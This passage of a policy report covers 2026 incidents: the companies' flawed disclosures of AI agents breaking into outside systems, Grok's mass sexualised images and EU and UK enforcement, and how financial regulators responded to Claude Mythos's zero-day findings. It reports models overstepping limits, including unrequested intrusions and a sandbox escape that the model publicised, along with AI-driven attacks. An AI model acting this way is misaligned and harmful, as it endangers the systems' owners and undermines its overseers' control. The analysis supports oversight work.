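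Both companies also brought in outside reviewers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic agreed to let METR study its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and to employees, who could share confidential information. But the companies arranged these reviews themselves, and Anthropic has to agree to any extension of METR's study.

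The companies' first accounts contained omissions and errors. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the warnings in May and June, which became public five weeks later. Anthropic's July report miscounted the incidents and gave an explanation that the company later abandoned. Both companies published before they had finished investigating, so the omissions do not prove that they meant to mislead anyone. Waiting for a complete account would have left victims and other developers uninformed for longer.

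The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) repeats an early mistake. It dates the break-ins to between April and July, which leaves out the January case.

The published reports also leave questions open. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had entered, which protects them from further attacks but means outsiders cannot work out how many Europeans the incidents affected. OpenAI's technical report focuses on the technology, and the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs of trouble. The report includes the fact that on-call staff let the June test continue, but not what they knew about the events in May.

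Outsiders also cannot confirm that there were no other cases. Anthropic searched its own records and used its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search was far larger than a regulator could do by hand, but Anthropic's first attempt had missed an incident. According to Euronews, the experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel were concerned that many incidents at AI companies may go unreported.

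Compulsory reporting might not have brought these cases to light sooner. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. If the deadline applied here, OpenAI had until 25 July and told the Commission in time. Anthropic had until about 29 July and published on 30 July, so whether it met the deadline depends on how long before publication it told the Commission. For the January case, the five days would not have started until August.

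The AI Office can ask for the records of the May and June warnings, the victims' names and the instructions Anthropic gave to Irregular without waiting for such reports. If the companies claim that the research exemption protects these documents, the EU's courts may have to decide how far the exemption extends.

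## Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did harm around the start of 2026 by doing what its users asked, unlike the AI agents that broke into outside systems without their developers asking them to. X, the social network Musk also controls, has included Grok since 2024. Users could ask Grok's X account to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result publicly.

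### How many images Grok made

In late 2025 users found that Grok would edit photos in response to requests such as "put her in a bikini". Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On 29 December X added a photo-editing feature, and many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions.

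One of the two main estimates of the scale comes from The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), which covers nine days in which Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. Almost 2 million of those showed women.

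CCDH's figure for children is less certain. About 0.5% of the sample, or roughly 100 images, appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the analysis had mistaken just 50 adults for children, the true figure would be about 11,500, and if it had missed 50 children, it would be about 34,500.

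Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Sexualised pictures are also not always illegal. The totals are therefore better evidence of how freely Grok produced this material than of the number of victims.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that celebrities and politicians were among the targets, but that users needed only an ordinary photo from the internet to make the images. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that some pictures showed children undressed, in sexual positions or being physically hurt. This harm ranks high under the severity test in the OECD's guidance, partly because nobody can take back a picture that strangers have copied.

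### What xAI changed and how X defended itself

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on using it to undress people on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. X also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

After the first step, fewer people could make such images, but anyone who paid still could. The second step did not cover every version of Grok. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images afterwards, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

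Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

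X publicly defended itself by placing responsibility on users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Users chose the victims and wrote the requests, but xAI decided what Grok would refuse. X let Grok publish the results, so the pictures were already public by the time X could punish the users who requested them. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

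### The Digital Services Act's test for systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has its own test for systemic risk, based on the effects of an online service rather than the capabilities of a model. The test applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission has designated X as one of these platforms.

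Article 34 of the DSA sets out four groups of risk. An image generator inside a social network can contribute to all of them.

| Group of risk | How an image generator could add to it |
|---|---|
| The spread of illegal content | It produces child sexual abuse material and the platform distributes it |
| Harm to fundamental rights | It violates the dignity and privacy of the people shown |
| Harm to public debate, elections or public security | It helps someone to discredit a candidate with a fake picture |
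| Gender-based violence, or serious harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being | It helps users to humiliate women and bully children |

The main duties follow a yearly cycle:

1. The platform assesses how severe and how probable each risk is. It has to include risks from the design of its service and from related systems, such as its algorithms.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.
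3. An independent auditor, whom the platform chooses and pays, checks whether it has met its duties. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.
4. The platform sends its risk assessment and the audit report to the Commission and later publishes them, though it may remove confidential information.

In addition to its yearly assessment, a platform must assess any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks before introducing it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

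If someone makes a sexual deepfake with a program on a home computer, a platform's duties begin when the picture appears on that platform. On X, the same service could take the request, publish the picture and recommend it to other users, so the company could have intervened at each stage.

### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It is also checking whether X submitted the separate assessment required before Grok's functions went live (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

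The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, including some about antisemitic posts the chatbot had generated that summer, according to the Commission statement reproduced by IT-Online. In January the Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

The strongest published evidence against X comes from its own reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item".

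Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its yearly assessment because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission appears to agree, since it describes Grok as a tool developed by the provider of X. If a platform could leave out a chatbot built into its service, the assessment would cover few of the platform's newest risks.

The case was still undecided on 3 December, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings. If it does, X can examine the file and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether there was a breach and whether to impose a fine. The Commission can also accept binding promises from X, or impose temporary measures if X does not make meaningful changes.

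Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and did not publish preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram until 3 December 2026. It faulted Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics that scammers used repeatedly (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had at least identified the risk in its yearly reports, so X would find it harder to defend reports that left Grok out altogether.

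An earlier case suggests that X may both cooperate with the Commission and challenge it in court. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies the following July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). But X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the December decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

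### What Britain, Indonesia and Malaysia did

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later, two weeks before the Commission did. The Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take measures to keep it away from users and remove it quickly.

Ofcom has sent X legally binding requests for information. It also planned to run its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests show what users can do, so the regulator does not have to rely on the company's account of its safeguards.

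During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could sometimes see pornography that X had meant to restrict. X fixed this immediately. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case remains open and Ofcom will give another update by the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

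The case exposed a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share material with one another. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, without searching the web, generally falls outside the Act unless the picture is pornographic, and even then the duty is to check users' ages.

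Other British rules cover part of the gap. The privacy regulator is investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully when they developed and deployed Grok. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. A government can impose a block within days, without first proving that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, so blocking appeals to countries with little other influence over a foreign provider. But a block stops lawful uses of the chatbot, and determined users can often get around it. The European and British investigations are much slower, but they could force X to change how it assesses new features.

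### The free-expression objection

Regulators accept that blocking a site can harm free expression. Ofcom can ask a court to order a block in the most serious cases, but says that the law sets a "high bar" and that it is unlikely to make such requests routinely. Blocking X would cut off access to news and political argument as well as deepfakes.

Narrower rules can also block legitimate images. A filter that refuses every picture of a real person in swimwear would stop some abuse, but it would also block satire of a politician or an adult's edits to a holiday photo. The US government's support for X in the earlier DSA case has added to the political pressure on the Commission. The Commission's spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens.

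The objection is strong against blocking an entire network but weak against stopping child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whether or not AI made it. Degrading but non-explicit pictures of adults are the difficult cases. The DSA requires proportionate measures, which leaves room for argument about which of these pictures a filter should block.

### Why rules for catastrophic capabilities fit poorly

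xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but none of the four risks that every signatory must assess covers sexual images. The AI Act's systemic risks include threats to fundamental rights, but xAI could argue that Grok's sexualised images don't qualify because older and cheaper models can also undress people in photos.

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually measure what a skilled or determined person could do with a model in the worst case. With Grok, the harm came from how easy the feature was to use, how many people used it and how publicly the results appeared. The same model would have caused far less harm in a program with a few hundred users and no way to share the results.

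The safeguards needed also differ. A filter that stops 99% of requests may be inadequate against biological weapons, because a single success could kill many people. The same filter would have let through 30,000 of Grok's 3 million sexualised images, but it would have spared most of the victims. Such a filter is an ordinary product-safety measure and would not have required any advance in AI safety research.

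### The EU's ban on systems that make such images

The July amendment to the AI Act added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the effort, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

The first covers AI systems that make realistic fake pictures, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in a sexual act, without the person's explicit consent. The consent must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The second covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell, put into service or use such systems in the EU.

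Almost any image generator could be misused in this way, so whether the ban applies also depends on the provider's precautions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms. Grok on X meets both conditions. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

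The ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because a fake picture of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without obviously showing her intimate parts or sexual activity. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The ban also came too late for last winter's images, so the Commission's case over those is still based on the DSA.

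Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another prohibition when it could have enforced the existing rules more vigorously. This is a good argument in X's case, because the DSA already required the company to assess Grok before the images spread. But the new ban also covers small websites that exist only to digitally undress people, which fall outside the DSA's systemic-risk duties.

Enforcing the ban against those sites is harder. The day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has therefore also used the DSA to question the services through which people find them. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risk and what they were doing to keep users away from the apps.

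## Claude Mythos and the financial authorities

xAI gave Grok's photo editor to every user of X and restricted it later. Anthropic did the reverse in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It kept the model off the market and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Within days, central bankers were asking what criminals could do to the world's banks with a similar model.

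### What Anthropic announced

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day if the program's developers do not yet know about it and so have not fixed it. Finding zero-days used to take rare expertise, and many went unfixed for years.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three cases in which developers had already issued patches:

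- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

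Many other flaws had no patch yet, and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its descriptions of the flaws. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can check whether it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw is until they see the description.

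The programme, Project Glasswing, had 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

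Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. It wrote that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers could build models with the same ability without trying to. The following week, OpenAI announced that it was sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built for security work, with a limited number of vetted users.

### How the model reached the G20's agenda

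Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington that same week for the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos dominated the talks, though most attendees had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict, private credit and government debt. The day before the meetings began, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had warned that the global monetary system was not prepared for AI's growing risks (AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026)).

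Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, suggested in a speech at Columbia University that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

The FSB began by collecting what its members knew. Tiff Macklem, the Canadian central bank governor who heads its committee for monitoring risks, said it would share the information so that everyone had the same facts. He also said there was "no immediate crisis", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

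Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (18 May), based on a Financial Times report, describes a planned briefing, requested by Bailey, for finance ministries and central banks. The FSB has no power to summon an AI company, so the briefing depended on Anthropic's agreement. Neither the FSB nor Anthropic appears to have published an account of it.

At a meeting in Paris on 18 and 19 May, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to share information and draw up concrete measures against cyberattacks that use the most advanced models, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026). In June the G7's leaders called for coordination between financial regulators, banks and technology companies (MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026)). The US Treasury describes an earlier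 exercise, building on one in 2024, in which the authorities simulated a large cyberattack on all the G7 countries.

Bailey raised the issue with a larger group of governments in his letter to the G20, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) published on 31 August. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his two previous letters had focused on other dangers. In the new one, he warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and could undermine confidence across markets because so many firms depend on a few technology suppliers.

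News reports differed slightly from the FSB on the letter's best-known phrase, "most immediate concern". The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* and Seers's report for Reuters both present AI-driven cyber risk as the most immediate concern facing the whole financial system. The FSB's press release uses the phrase in a passage about frontier models, so Bailey may have meant only that cyber risk was the most immediate danger from those models. The letter also warned about borrowing and high share prices.

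Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for several of them, or a shared supplier, failing at once, and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no working software. He also asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models, since many countries have no safeguards for this. Neither the financial body he spoke for nor most of its members could control release decisions.

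### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

The fullest explanation of the danger is Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note from June that gives its authors' views and not necessarily the IMF's. They argue that the main threat to financial stability comes from the speed and scale of attacks, more than from new kinds of attack. Their argument has six steps:

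1. AI finds flaws faster, and attackers need less money and expertise to use them.
2. Defenders have less time to react. The gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has shortened markedly. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered, 65% less than a year earlier.
3. Many institutions run the same operating systems, open-source code and cloud services, so one flaw exposes them all.
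4. Many also depend on the same few suppliers. A break-in at a supplier can stop the work of a bank whose own systems are sound.
5. Payments, settlement or trading fail at several institutions at once, and the disruption spreads to firms that deal with them.
6. Customers and investors lose confidence. Banks struggle to borrow, and firms that need cash sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and weakens other firms.

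A hypothetical example shows why the third step matters. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that three or more have an outage in the same month is about 1 in 9,000. If the only cause is a flaw in a program they all use, and exploiting it stops all ten, the chance is 1 in 100. Each bank is equally reliable in both cases, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

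Technical faults have already shown that a problem in one shared system can disrupt core markets. Adrian and colleagues cite an outage in the euro area's payment services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023.

The last step is more speculative, and the note does not estimate how likely the whole sequence is. Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, describes one way it could happen. In that scenario, according to The Record, attackers overwrite data in the financial infrastructure, and restoring it could take years. People who no longer trust their account balances then withdraw their money.

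Shared software also helps defenders, because one patch can protect every institution that installs it. The danger is greatest for those that install it late. Adrian and colleagues expect developing countries to be more exposed, since their banks often have fewer security staff and rely on small software firms that issue patches slowly. Software built for a single customer may give these banks some protection, because AI is less effective against it.

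The note recommends dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move between parts, overseeing shared suppliers more closely, and reporting incidents in a common format. It also recommends exercises that test whether banks could restart their computers and whether they would run short of cash during a long outage. Supervisors can do most of this without knowing exactly how capable Mythos is, which matters because there was little independent evidence of its capabilities.

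### How much of the evidence came from Anthropic

The note's annex lists five main sources on Mythos. Four are Anthropic's own documents, and the fifth is AISI's April evaluation.

| Finding about Mythos Preview | Who produced it | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| It found thousands of serious flaws | Anthropic | Developers patched the published examples, and Mozilla reported its own results |
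| It scored 84% on a test of attacking Firefox, against 15.2% for the previous best model | Anthropic | None cited in the IMF note |
| It escaped a sandbox during a test and published details of how it had done so | Anthropic | None cited in the IMF note |
| It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network | AISI | AISI is itself independent, but the network had no defenders |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the best evidence from a user of Mythos. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's report that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla added that a single such bug in a well-protected program would have been a "red-alert" in 2025.

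Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it knows its own code and had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its product. The comparison between 271 and 22 still needs care, because Mozilla searched different versions of Firefox and may not have put the same effort into both searches. Outsiders also cannot easily examine the individual flaws. *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* counts only three public vulnerability records that credit the model by name, because most of the fixes did not get their own record.

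The announcement had started an argument over whether Mythos was a real leap or an ordinary improvement that Anthropic was promoting. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) treats the Firefox figures as important new data, and they make it hard to dismiss the model as publicity. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, also said that Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", though his bank was a launch partner.

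This evidence supports the IMF note's first step well but the others much less. Mozilla showed that the model could find flaws in a browser, and its developers fixed them before anyone reported an attack. Neither Mozilla nor AISI tested whether an attack could make several banks fail together. CrowdStrike's figures on attack speed come from real intrusions, but the company sells protection against them and was another Glasswing partner.

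### The attacks that came in the autumn

For several months, software companies issued far more patches, but attacks did not rise to match. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment in November.

| Date in 2026 | What officials or reporters had observed |
|---|---|
| 31 August | More patches, but no widespread use of the newly disclosed flaws in attacks |
| 22 September | Patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks |
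| 3 November | Still no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, though the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months |
| 24 November | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

The last two entries seem to conflict. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, whereas the later statement concerned attacks on known weaknesses. The NCSC may also have needed several weeks to recognise a pattern in victims' reports. The size of the rise is hard to judge because neither of the two main news accounts of the November statement gives a number.

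The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that turn a model into an agent with hacking tools. These frameworks were designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and that the FBI had warned of its use by criminals and state-sponsored groups.

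According to the NCSC, these frameworks make attackers faster, more persistent and more thorough, at low cost. But they exploited only known weaknesses and gave attackers only tools they could already have obtained. They also create a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone designs one that creates less. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

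One attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, required little skill. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without explaining how to search. After 90 minutes the agent had found and used a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described the case in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). He said his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

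These attacks support the IMF note's prediction of greater speed and scale more than they support the alarm about Mythos. Attackers did not need a frontier model, so keeping one off the market could not have stopped them. The attacks also fell well short of the financial crisis that Bailey asked firms to prepare for. The NCSC reported outages and compromised systems in several sectors, but no chain of failures among banks.

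Some security companies were turning away new clients because they could not handle the rise in attacks, according to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, although others in the industry disagreed. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

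Stronger models could also make events in the autumn a poor guide to what comes next. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy network in AISI's latest tests, and that on 1 December the NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### Who received access and who did not

In April, large American banks could test Mythos Preview, while most European banks could not. JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner, and the chief executives of Morgan Stanley and BNY confirmed that their banks were also working with the model. Executives at a large European bank and a European financial infrastructure group told the Financial Times they had not had a chance to try it. The bank executive said the problem was serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was too early to know.

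Public authorities were divided in the same way. AISI had tested the model, and some US authorities were believed to have access. Some European regulators complained that they had not been kept informed. Asked how his agency was responding, François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, said it was "now contemplating what is the right answer". He added that the agency had been hiring security specialists and was not starting from nothing.

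Banks without access to the model could not use it to search for flaws in their own programs, which nobody else would patch. Regulators without access could not check whether Anthropic was right about the danger, and had to rely on the company or on colleagues in Britain and the United States. Macklem's promise to share information would help regulators with this problem, but it would not help banks search their programs.

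Organisations outside the programme also received some protection. A bank in Kenya that patches a Linux flaw is as safe from that flaw as JPMorgan Chase, even if it has never used Mythos. But the benefit depends on having staff to install the patch promptly, which is why Adrian and colleagues warn of a growing gap between richer and poorer countries.

### Should a company decide who can defend itself?

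There is a good case for what Anthropic did. Releasing the model to everyone would have let criminals search for the same flaws as Mozilla, without giving Mozilla a head start. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, the flaws would have remained until someone else found them. Favouring organisations that maintain widely used software also made sense, because each of their patches protects many others.

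That reasoning is stronger for the Linux Foundation than for JPMorgan Chase. A bank that repairs its private systems mainly protects itself and its customers, and gains an advantage over banks that cannot do the same. Anthropic's announcement did not explain why one American bank became a launch partner, or how a bank in another country could qualify. The company also had a commercial interest, since participants who used up their free credits would become paying customers.

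Anthropic may not have made every decision alone. *Anthropic to brief leading finance ministries, central banks* attributes the continued restrictions in May to a White House request. But government involvement would not answer a foreign bank's objection, because the bank had no more influence over the White House than over Anthropic. The June withdrawal order, which cut off foreign users of two later Anthropic models, showed how quickly access could disappear.

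A head start is also temporary. By July, Kimi K3 could take over the same simulated network as Mythos Preview, though less reliably, and Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. Restricted release can therefore give organisations some months for repairs, but this is of little use to those that learn about the problem only afterwards. Adrian and colleagues similarly conclude that countries cannot rely on limiting access to a few models.

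Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but saw no governance framework for such decisions. Bailey said that rules written too soon may miss their target or distort the technology's development, but "if you go too late things can get out of control".

A narrower remedy would avoid much of this difficulty. Developers could publish their criteria for early access, and the FSB or another public body could nominate important banks and payment systems from countries the developer had overlooked. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

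In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that apply and qualify. Glasswing members transfer to one of these levels, called Specialized Access. Teams can now apply without an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

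## Dependence on a few suppliers and the borrowing behind AI

IMF staff described how a cyberattack could lead to a chain of bank failures because many banks use the same few technology suppliers. A fire, software fault or bankruptcy at one of those suppliers could also interrupt services at many banks. The suppliers are borrowing heavily to build data centres for the AI boom, which ties them to the financial system in a second way.

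### From chip-making machines to models

Several industries contribute to an AI model before a bank can use it. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A manufacturer uses these machines to make chips, usually to another company's design. Cloud companies install the chips and fast memory in data centres and rent out the computing power. AI developers use this computing power to train their models and run them for customers.

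| Step | Leading suppliers | Reported share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | One company has 80% or more |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | One company has 80% or more |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | One company has 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies have over 60% |
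| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Three companies have over 60% |
| Access to models over the internet | Not named | Three companies have over 60% |

These shares appear in the United Nations Panel's July 2026 report. Most of them come originally from *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper that two OECD staff members wrote for competition authorities. The paper leaves out model development and instead lists chip-design software, where Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens lead. The Panel gives no separate source for its figure on models, so that figure is the least well supported in the table.

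Jackson and Hogg caution that they did not define each market as a competition authority would. A different definition can change how concentrated a market appears. Nvidia has over 80% of sales of graphics processors for AI, but Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own clouds. In China, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the market for AI chips in 2025 and Huawei had 28%. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) cites more exact global estimates for 2023 by Gambacorta and Shreeti, who also described the AI supply chain for the BIS. They put Nvidia's share of graphics processors at 90% and the three largest cloud companies' combined share at 74%.

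ASML may be the hardest of these companies to replace, since no other firm has sold machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which is needed to make the newest chips. TSMC's management said in 2024 that the company's technology went into 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, its software for programming its chips. A customer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite programs and reconfigure a data centre.

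The Panel took its geographical figures from two studies. Stanford University's AI Index counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Their count leaves out clusters that outsiders don't know about.

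The effect of a failure would depend on where in the supply chain it happened. If a cloud company's data centres went down, a bank could lose its AI tools within minutes. If TSMC stopped production, existing data centres would keep running, but cloud companies could not expand as planned, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Late deliveries of Nvidia chips in 2024 were a key reason one cloud company lowered its forecast of AI revenue for 2025.

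### How the Financial Stability Board would monitor dependence

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) how authorities could monitor the financial sector's use of AI. The FSB's members had plenty of experience with outside suppliers, but little of it concerned AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) sets out four criteria for judging a supplier, along with possible indicators.

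| Criterion | What an authority needs to know | A possible indicator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would losing the service seriously impair a bank? | Number of critical AI services in banks' registers | Few authorities ask, and they rely on banks' own judgement |
| Concentration | How many banks rely on the same few suppliers? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | Banks have little ability to monitor AI firms or their suppliers |
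| Substitutability | Could a bank change supplier in time? | Estimated cost and time of switching | Little evidence that authorities study this in depth |
| Systemic relevance | Could a failure affect many institutions or the wider system? | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI | Definitions of AI differ, so countries are hard to compare |

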